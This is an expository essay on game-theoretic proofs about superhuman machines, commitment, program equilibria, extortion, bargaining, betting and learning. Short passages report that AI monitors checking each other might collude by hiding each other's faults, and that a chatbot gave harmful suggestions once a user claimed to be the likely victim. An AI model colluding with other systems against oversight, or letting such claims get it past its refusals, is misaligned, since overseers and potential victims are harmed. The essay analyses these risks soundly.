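Suppose the machine continues at every turn before its last, which is move 5 when it is player 1 and move 6 when it is player 2. If it reaches that last turn, it stops with probability 0.6 and continues with probability 0.4. The human knows this strategy.

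As player 1, the human could stop at move 5 for a payoff of 6, and stopping earlier gives less. Continuing to the end gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. So the human never stops, and the machine gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6.

As player 2, the human could stop at move 4 and get 6. If the human instead continues and stops at move 6, should the game get that far, the human's expected payoff is again 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. The machine's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6.

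Over the pair, the human scores 12.4 and the machine 13.2. The human scores lower despite playing a best response to the machine's strategy in both roles. The machine also meets the average condition in both roles, even with the lemma's inflated figure of 4.3. A longer game doesn't help this time, because with m moves and the same probabilities, the human gets 2m + 0.4 and the machine 2m + 1.2.

The proof fails at the inference that a best-responding player must get more than the other player. This inference holds when the best response is to stop just before the opponent does. Here, however, the machine continues just often enough to make continuing worthwhile for the human, and it gets most of the benefit by often stopping first.

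The result depends on whether Access includes the machine's random draws. In this example, the human knows the machine's probabilities but not how its draws will turn out. If the human could copy both the source code and the seed of its random number generator, the human could predict the machine's next move, and randomising would not help the machine. The human would then get 13.6 and the machine 9.6. So if the human must play a best response, the centipede argument works against machines that don't randomise and machines whose random draws the human can predict, but not against a machine that can keep its draws private.

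A superhuman machine may still conflict with the other assumptions, because it would have to avoid being outperformed in every game, and some game other than the centipede might produce the contradiction.

### Whether such a human is unpredictable

Access and Rationality seem to make the human predictable. The machine knows its own strategy. If it also knows the human's payoffs, and knows that the human is rational and has Access, it can calculate the human's best response as easily as the human can. In the example, the human has only one best response, which is to continue throughout as player 1, and as player 2 to continue until move 6 and then stop. A rational human will choose it, although other strategies are available.

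If Strategic Unpredictability means only that freedom, it is compatible with the other assumptions but adds nothing to the proof, because the human never uses it. If it means that the machine cannot predict the human, it conflicts with Access and Rationality in any game where one reply is better than all the others. The three assumptions about the human would then be inconsistent even without a superhuman machine. They are consistent only where several replies tie for best, as they do in matching pennies against an opponent who flips a fair coin.

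Ismail gives an answer of sorts in a footnote to the 2022 version, citing a separate theorem that two players cannot, in general, both be rational and predict each other correctly. A human with Access predicts the machine correctly, so a rational machine could not also predict the human. This holds if a rational machine must best-respond to the strategy it predicts, but the machine in the example does not. It correctly predicts that the human will continue at move 5, so it could get 8 rather than an average of 7.6 by always stopping at move 6. But a human with Access would see that plan, stop at move 5 and leave the machine with 5. The machine does better by binding itself to continue some of the time, which game theorists call commitment. This works only because Access, which was supposed to be the human's advantage, lets the human see the commitment.

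### Dropping one assumption

Ismail also claims that the theorem is "tight", meaning that any three of the four assumptions are consistent. Without Superhuman Machine, nothing restricts what the machine does, so the other three don't conflict. Without Access, the human can only best-respond to a guess, which may be wrong. Without Rationality, the human may play badly. Without Strategic Unpredictability, the machine might predict the human exactly, perhaps by programming the human's brain, and reply accordingly.

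These arguments show that the proof stops working once an assumption is dropped. To show that the remaining three are consistent, Ismail would need an example in which they all hold. When Superhuman Machine is one of the three, the example must include a machine that meets all of that assumption's conditions in every game, and Ismail doesn't describe one. No such machine can exist if the human outperforms whenever some winning strategy exists and the average applies to player 1 alone, because the definition of "superhuman" then contradicts itself.

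Access seems the most likely premise for a real general-purpose system and its users to fail. People who negotiate with an AI system normally see what it does, but not the probabilities with which it would have done other things. Someone with a copy of its program could run it ahead of time to see how it would respond in a short game, but a longer game has too many possible positions for that. Rationality is nearly as demanding, since it requires the human to play a best response in every game, including ones the size of chess.

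King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) puts the result more strongly, stating that if the three assumptions about the human hold, "an AGI cannot exist". This is misleading because the same machine could be superhuman against people who can't read its strategy but not against someone who can. Showing a person the strategy changes the contest without changing the machine's abilities.

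### The policy recommendations

To protect Strategic Unpredictability, Ismail recommended in 2022 strictly regulating digital cloning of the human brain and banning a superhuman AI from accessing the brain. To protect Access, Ismail recommended making AI research widely, "if not publicly", accessible. The 2023 recommendations are milder, with policymakers controlling access to specific human data and letting selected researchers and policymakers see research on superhuman machines. The 2024 abstract has no recommendations, and in the King's College London piece Ismail leaves policymakers to decide how far such a system would serve society.

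The recommendations follow less directly from the theorem than suggested in the preprint. The player in the proof needs Access, during play, to the strategy they are facing. A customer haggling with the machine does not get that Access just because a panel of researchers has read the design documents. There may be good reasons to let outsiders inspect advanced systems, but the theorem does not provide one, and the six-move example shows that a visible strategy can help the machine.

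Controlling personal data is easier to defend, because a machine that can predict a particular person can often exploit them. Prediction doesn't require copying a brain, though, since a shopkeeper can predict what a regular customer will order. This weakens Ismail's suggestion that the no-cloning theorem, which forbids exact copies of an unknown quantum state, would help to keep people unpredictable if the brain works by quantum mechanics.

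### Is outscoring the other player the right test?

Against the randomising machine in the six-move game, the human has several reasonable options. One is to copy the machine's own strategy in both roles, which by symmetry always produces a tie. Another is to stop just before the machine's last turn. The totals for a pair of games are:

| Human's strategy | Human gets | Machine gets |
|---|---|---|
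| Best response | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Copy the machine | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Stop just before the machine's last turn | 12 | 8 |
| Stop at the first opportunity | 6 | 2 |

The human who earns the most is the only one the machine outscores. By giving up 0.4 points, that human could finish 4 points ahead of the machine, which would earn 5.2 fewer. If the points are money and the human cares only about money, that would be a foolish trade. It makes sense only for someone who wants to outscore the machine, and the payoffs in the table don't reflect that person's preferences.

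Another, older problem is that different players' payoffs may not be comparable. Doubling all the machine's payoffs would leave both players' best responses unchanged, but the machine would then "outperform" the human in many contests it used to lose. The average condition makes the definition reward spite less, but the problem remains because the condition still pools the two players' payoffs.

### Super-Nash performance and optimin

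Ismail, who now goes by Mehmet Mars Seven, has since proposed a test that compares each player's payoff with what the same player would get in a Nash equilibrium, instead of comparing the players with each other (Ismail 2023, *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*). Super-Nash performance requires that each player still gets at least the equilibrium payoff if the other departs from the plan for their own profit. Two machines that always cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma don't meet this requirement, because they get more than the equilibrium payoff together but either would get less than that against a defector. There must also be at least one game in which every player is guaranteed strictly more than the equilibrium payoff.

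The solution concept that meets this standard is optimin, which Ismail (2019) introduced in *One for all, all for one*. Suppose two players tacitly agree on a pair of strategies, but nothing binds them to it. Each player works out the worst payoff they could get by keeping to the agreement, assuming the other would break it only for a higher payoff. An agreement is an optimin if no other agreement would raise one player's worst payoff without lowering the other's.

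Ismail illustrates this with a game in which the players choose at the same time. With every payoff divided by five, which makes no difference to the argument, the game is:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 20, 20 | 20, 21 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 21, 20 | 19, 19 | 0, 42 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 42, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where each player gets 1. At Top and Left each gets 20, but this isn't an equilibrium, because the column player could get 21 by switching to Centre. That switch would still leave the row player with 20. Switching to Right would hurt the row player, but the column player would lose 20 points, so it doesn't count. By the same reasoning the column player is also sure of 20, and Top and Left is the optimin. At Middle and Centre each gets 19, but the column player could switch to Right for 42 and leave the row player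 with nothing.

For any Nash equilibrium, some optimin guarantees every player at least their equilibrium payoff. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so each player's worst case is their equilibrium payoff. If no agreement improves on those worst cases, the equilibrium is itself an optimin. Otherwise, some agreement is at least as good for everyone in the worst case and better for someone. Ismail proved that the search for such improvements ends at an optimin in every finite game, even with mixed strategies. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which agreements are optimins, so there is no need to compare payoffs between players.

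In the six-move centipede, if the players can't randomise, the only optimin is for both to continue throughout. The worst that can happen to player 1 is that player 2 stops at move 6, which leaves player 1 with 5. Player 1 has nothing to gain by stopping early, so player 2 is sure of 7. A machine that plays this way in both roles against a human who best-responds gets 12 points, and the human gets 16. The human has outperformed the machine by the standard of Ismail's theorem. But the machine gets four times the 3 points it would have got from backward induction, and it comfortably passes the super-Nash test. The super-Nash test seems much better than the theorem's standard if the aim is to build systems that do well for themselves and for the people they deal with.

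The concept also picks out cases where cooperation is too risky. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus a reward r, and the other gets the lower number minus r. The Nash equilibrium is for both to say 2, whatever the reward. With r = 2, if both players say 100, either can profit only by switching to 99, which would leave the other with 97, so the optimin is to say 100. With r = 60, a player could profitably go as low as 41, which would leave the other with −19, and the optimin is to say 2. Ismail notes that people also choose lower numbers when the reward grows.

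*Super-Nash Performance* (2025) is the published version of this work. In King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025), Ismail describes optimin as being as significant an improvement over Nash equilibrium as Nash equilibrium was over earlier concepts. That seems too strong. The two concepts coincide in two-person zero-sum games, as *Super-Nash Performance* acknowledges, and in a single prisoner's dilemma the optimin is still for both players to defect. Some games have several optimins, and two machines could aim for different ones. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only opponents who switch for their own profit. The machine that always continues in the centipede game is guaranteed 12 points, but a human who stops at the first opportunity in both roles leaves it with 2. The human gives up 10 points by stopping, and optimin assumes that nobody would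 do this.

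## Proofs about commitment, bargaining and betting

In a two-person zero-sum game, extra knowledge or skill never lowers the payoff a player can guarantee, but in a general-sum game it can lower the payoff the player actually gets, because an opponent who knows about the advantage may behave differently. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that being more intelligent or a better debater is often a handicap in bargaining. He wrote that "weakness is often strength" and that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Later theorems state parts of this claim precisely.

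### Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The payoffs below are those in *Elements of Game Theory* (2015):

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver decides by tossing a fair coin, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5 and leads to a crash a quarter of the time.

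Suppose the first driver locks the steering wheel and the second driver sees it. The second can get 2 by swerving or 1 by crashing, so a sensible driver swerves and the first gets 4. Locking the wheel takes no intelligence, and it works because the second driver can be relied on to respond sensibly. It would be much riskier against a drunk driver.

Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, considered a player who always predicts the opponent's choice correctly. In Chicken, an opponent who knows this can go straight. The predictor foresees it and swerves, getting a payoff of 2 while the opponent gets 4. Of the 78 essentially different two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, Brams found six, including Chicken, in which known omniscience hurts the omniscient player in this way. Brams suggested resolving the paradox by letting the players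 take turns changing their choices after the opening. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that this doesn't resolve it for normal games.

A person could use the same trick on a superhuman predictor, but only if the predictor can't fix its own choice first. Predicting how an opponent learns can also be an advantage. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) simulates Chicken between learning programs that account for each other's learning. Sometimes one program went straight most of the time and trained the other to swerve almost always.

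### When commitment helps

Schelling's main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Any buyer can say "I won't pay more", so the seller may not believe it. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who sees the contract and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

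The seller must be able to see the bet, and it must be hard to undo. Otherwise, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the seller has already made a binding promise not to go below $19,000, there is no sale. When people bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, and both then lose a deal they wanted.

An AI system might be good at making commitments because its developers can lock its program and show it to others. But if a customer can get the program changed by complaining to the developers, they are in the same position as the third party to the bet.

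Game theorists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader and the other player the follower. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage with this game, where the leader chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player therefore picks Left, and each gets 1. If the row player leads by committing to Down, the column player follows with Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader does better by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.49, the follower expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so picks Right, and the leader averages 2.49. At probability 0.5, the follower is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) notes that the usual solution concept,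 strong Stackelberg equilibrium, breaks such ties in the leader's favour. The follower then picks Right, and the leader averages 2.5.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy always does at least as well as in their best Nash equilibrium, because they can commit to the strategy they would play there. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that this isn't true of commitments to a single action. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads loses the round. In a two-person zero-sum game, a mixed commitment can never earn more than the game's value, so committing gives an advantage only in general-sum games, such as the centipede game in which Ismail's machine could profit from being visible.

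### Programs that can read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes how reading each other's code makes cooperation stable even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects.

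CliqueBot is fragile, since a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about its own behaviour before it can act. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If a short enough proof of it exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists.

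Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) emphasise in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that intuition is misleading here. CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. But by the same reasoning with the actions reversed, two CupodBots each prove that the other will defect, so both defect.

Another method is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates outright with some small probability and simulates otherwise. The chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, which every program in the chain copies. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players the number of simulations can grow without end, because each one starts nearly two more on average.

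Program equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. These include very unequal divisions, so reading each other's code doesn't determine who gets more. It does change which abilities are useful. DupocBot cooperates with a one-line program that always cooperates, but it defects against even a very capable program if it can't prove that the program will cooperate.

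Real systems usually have much less information about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a belief about which program it faced. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulated evolutionary process. They see this partly as a danger, because two AI systems that developers set to check each other might cooperate by hiding each other's faults.

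### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player may be able to control the relation between the two scores without showing the opponent any code. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered what they called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. Whatever the opponent does, the two players' long-run average scores satisfy a linear equation that the first player has chosen:

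α × (own score) + β × (opponent's score) + γ = 0

Press and Dyson use payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. One of their strategies, an example of what they call extortion, makes the player's gain above 1 three times the opponent's.

| Last round | Chance the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the opponent's |
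|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but the table gives a shorter one. The third column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round minus its move in the round just played, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it averages zero too. The extortioner's average gain above 1 is therefore exactly three times the opponent's.

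The opponent can choose only how large both gains are. If the opponent always defects, both players average 1. If the opponent always cooperates, both cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner then averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and the opponent 21/11 (about 1.91), the highest scores either can reach. Press and Dyson also proved that the equation still holds if the opponent remembers more of the match.

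So a rule defined by four numbers never falls behind in the long run, even against a superhuman machine. This is another reason to doubt that outscoring the opponent is a good test of ability. Two extortioners get only 1 each against each other, while two players who always cooperate get 3 each. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that generous strategies replace extortioners in simulated evolving populations, unless the population is very small. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting.

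An opponent who only wants a high score should give in to an extortioner who will never change. But if the extortioner might change, refusing to cooperate could bring a fairer division later. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against a program without being told that the opponent was a computer. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than generous programs, which let the human score higher. The strongly extortionate program earned €0.192 a round and the strongly generous one €0.237. People cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortion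 and 67.7 percent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost the person about 1.1 cents a round and the program about 2.9 cents.

The refusals depended on what people knew and how long they played. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half of them that they faced a computer. Against students who knew and played 500 rounds, the computer averaged 2.94 a round with extortion and 2.26 with generosity. Over the last 60 of those rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the other three conditions, extortion did no better than generosity, and it did worse when students didn't know they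 faced a computer.

People also try extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that these attempts succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation collapses in other games.

The study by Wang and colleagues seems the closest to how people would deal with a commercial AI system, since they would usually know it is a machine and might use it for years. Its results suggest that many would eventually accept an unfair division. However, customers may be able to switch to another provider, which the students couldn't do.

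### Bargaining when each side has a secret

In the house example, the seller knew how much the buyer would pay. Usually neither side knows the other's limit, and both have a reason to misstate their own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can prevent worthwhile deals however well the two sides bargain.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some range. If the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure has all of these properties:

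1. The players are in equilibrium, so neither expects to gain by acting differently.
2. Neither expects to lose by taking part, given their own value.
3. No outsider adds money.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

The theorem covers every procedure, including weeks of haggling, because a mediator could reproduce any equilibrium. The mediator would ask both sides for their values in confidence and then carry out the moves they would have made. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a player who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by bargaining differently without one.

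Suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability density of v exceeding c by d is 1 − d, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

One way to get honest answers is to have the buyer pay c and the seller receive v. Neither player can get a better price by lying, and the right trades all happen, but someone has to subsidize each trade by v − c, which is the whole gain from it. The expected subsidy is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller one.

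Without a subsidy, the players could use a double auction, in which both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium with these linear bids:

- seller's price = (2/3)c + 1/4
- buyer's price = (2/3)v + 1/12

The buyer's price is spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises an asking price s slightly, the sale price rises by half as much for every buyer bidding between s and 3/4, but the seller loses a profit of s − c on each buyer bidding exactly s. The gain and loss balance when s − c = ½(3/4 − s), which gives the seller's formula above. The same reasoning, with the roles reversed, gives the buyer's.

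The buyer's price is at least the seller's only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's value c by at least 1/4. For example, if the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a gain of 0.2. Writing d for v − c, integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an expected gain of 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game yields a higher expected gain in this case.

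More intelligence on either side can't recover the missing 16 percent while both values remain secret, but commitment and information do change the result. If the seller can make one final offer, a seller who doesn't know v does best by asking (1 + c)/2, while one who knows v can ask for almost all of it.

| Uniform case | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
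| Double auction, linear equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Seller makes a final offer without knowing v | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Seller makes a final offer knowing v | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

The theorem would not apply to a machine that could work out what each customer would pay, because it assumes that these values are private. Every worthwhile trade would happen, but the customers would gain nothing from trading.

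The theorem's other assumptions can fail as well. For example, if the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists later results showing that the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

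### Betting against someone who knows more

A machine with better information than anyone else could not get rich by betting against rational people who have no other reason to trade, according to a theorem in Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). The theorem assumes that traders don't like risk for its own sake and have made every trade worth making before any private information arrives. It also assumes that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given fact were true, though they may disagree about the facts. Each trader then learns something in private. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and acceptable to everyone, nobody strictly gains from it, and traders who strictly dislike risk don't trade at all. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

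In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two people, here Ann and Bob, consider a one-dollar bet at even odds. There are five possible pieces of evidence, with these probabilities:

| Evidence | Ann would win | Bob would win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. Bob can't distinguish 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Suppose the evidence is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3. Given what they know, each has a two-thirds chance of winning. If they reason no further, they bet.

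A more careful Ann asks when Bob would accept. If the evidence were 1, Bob would know it and refuse. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the evidence would have to be 2, which favours Bob, and Ann should refuse. Similarly, if the evidence were 5, Ann would know it and refuse. So if Bob saw "4 or 5" and Ann accepted, the evidence would have to be 4, which favours Ann, and Bob should refuse. Ann has actually seen "3 or 4", so she can work out that Bob will accept only if it is 3. The chances are then even and the bet is worth nothing. If they dislike risk even slightly, both decline.

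A machine's offer to bet is likewise evidence that taking the other side is a bad idea. Offering better odds doesn't help, since the machine would do so only if it still expected to win. The more people think the machine knows, the more reason they have to refuse. To profit, it would have to hide what it is, or find people who trade for other reasons, such as insurance or a need for cash, or people who overrate their own judgement, who are common in real markets.

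Milgrom and Stokey also showed that in equilibrium, price changes make each trader's private information redundant. They left open how the information gets into the price if the people who have it don't trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that assuming rational expectations avoids this question, because every trader can then already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection seems fair for real markets, where somebody has to trade first. A machine faster than everyone else might profit before the price adjusts.

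### Advice that an attacker can also read

A better-informed machine might be an adviser instead of a player. In October 2026, Mattsson and colleagues asked whether such an adviser can help people with good intentions without helping those with bad ones. They found that the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but listed some when the user claimed to be the likely victim, which an attacker can also claim.

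In their main model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game once, and an AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues proved that the AI cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the defender learns enough to compute an optimal strategy.
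- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to compute theirs.
- No situational awareness: the AI can't tell who is asking, so both players get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof relies on the close relationship between the two players' optimal strategies. The hard part of solving a large zero-sum game is finding which actions each player should use. The defender's optimal strategy is enough to work this out for both players. The attacker uses only the actions that do best against it, in proportions that make all the defender's chosen actions equally good. Solving linear equations gives those proportions. The proof excludes exceptional games with ties, in which there could be too many best replies for this method to work.

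Any two of the conditions are compatible if the attacker can't solve every game unaided. The AI could tell only the defender, tell everyone, or say nothing. But an ordinary computer with the full table of payoffs can solve any game in this model in a reasonable time. The attacker's only difficulty is that the work probably can't be divided efficiently among many processors. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a second class of games, in which finding the attacker's optimal strategy is as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a problem for which no fast method is known.

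The harm the theorem describes is also milder than it sounds. By the minimax theorem, a defender who plays the optimal strategy gets at least the value of the game, even if the attacker knows everything. Public advice only takes away the extra winnings such a defender would get from an attacker's mistakes.

In a second model, the AI knows a fact that the players don't. For example, a treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one, and they share the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender expects three quarters, but this advantage disappears if the AI tells both players. The AI can sometimes preserve an advantage for the defender by publishing only some of what it knows. In another game, some facts are useful only to the defender and others only to the attacker, and publishing just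 the first kind raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4.

In general-sum games, a competent and well-meaning adviser can make the defender worse off. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Defender guesses right | Defender declines | Defender guesses wrong |
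|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses L** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
| **Attacker chooses R** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. If the AI can privately tell the defender the state, it will, because a correct guess is always better for the defender than declining. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, and the defender gets only 2. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit to silence, but the attacker has no reason to believe a promise that the AI would want to break.

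Developers can try to avoid the main theorem's conclusion by giving up its third condition. Some already restrict their newest models to approved users at first. An AI could also ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an impostor, though an attacker will answer many questions if the advice is valuable enough.

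## Proofs about learning: why rational players may fail to predict each other

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so it helps if each player correctly predicts the other's strategy. The proofs about equilibrium don't show how players learn to do this. Two players who have never met have to learn each other's strategies by watching each other play. Rational players learn to predict each other if their beliefs satisfy one condition, but later theorems show that the condition is hard to meet. In some games, at least one of two perfectly rational players will never learn to predict the other.

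### Learning from a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using. After every round, players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the strategies that best fit what happened. They know their own payoffs and always choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use.

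For example, suppose Even thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Odd always shows heads, and that otherwise Odd tosses a fair coin. If Odd does always show heads, every round doubles the odds in favour of that explanation. They reach about one to one after ten rounds and about a thousand to one after twenty. If Even had given that explanation a probability of zero, no run of heads would have raised it.

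The same thing happens with any list of possible strategies. If Even initially gives the true strategy probability w, then Even's beliefs give every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. If Even's forecasts kept missing by a noticeable amount, the ratio of the probability Even gives the observed moves to their true probability would shrink towards zero. It can't fall below w, so the forecasts have to improve.

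Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players learn to predict the future course of the game and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. For any ε > 0, from some point on they play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational, and they never experiment just to see what happens.

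The condition holds, for example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round t, which could be infinite, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include what the other really does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that such players end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever from some round on. Their starting beliefs determine which outcome occurs.

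This example no longer works if the players also consider the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. The best response is then no longer on the list, so the grain of truth is lost.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

In matching pennies, a natural belief is that the opponent shows heads with some fixed probability. Suppose both players believe this, consider every probability equally likely at first, and care only about the current round. Suppose also that each has seen the other show heads in six of the first ten rounds. By Bayes' rule, each now expects heads with probability 7/12, or about 58 percent. Even, who wants the pennies to match, therefore shows heads for certain, and Odd, who wants them to differ, shows tails for certain.

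Both forecasts were badly wrong. Even gave heads a 58 percent chance when Odd was certain to show tails, and Odd gave heads the same chance when Even was certain to show it. More rounds won't fix this, because as the counts change, each player will show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. The players considered every possible fixed random mix, but their own reasoning led them to strategies that aren't fixed mixes.

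Adding the missing strategies to the list can go on without end, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If Odd adds Even's strategy to the possibilities, Odd's beliefs change, and so may Odd's best response. Even must then add Odd's new strategy, which may change Even's best response, and so on. To avoid this, the players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

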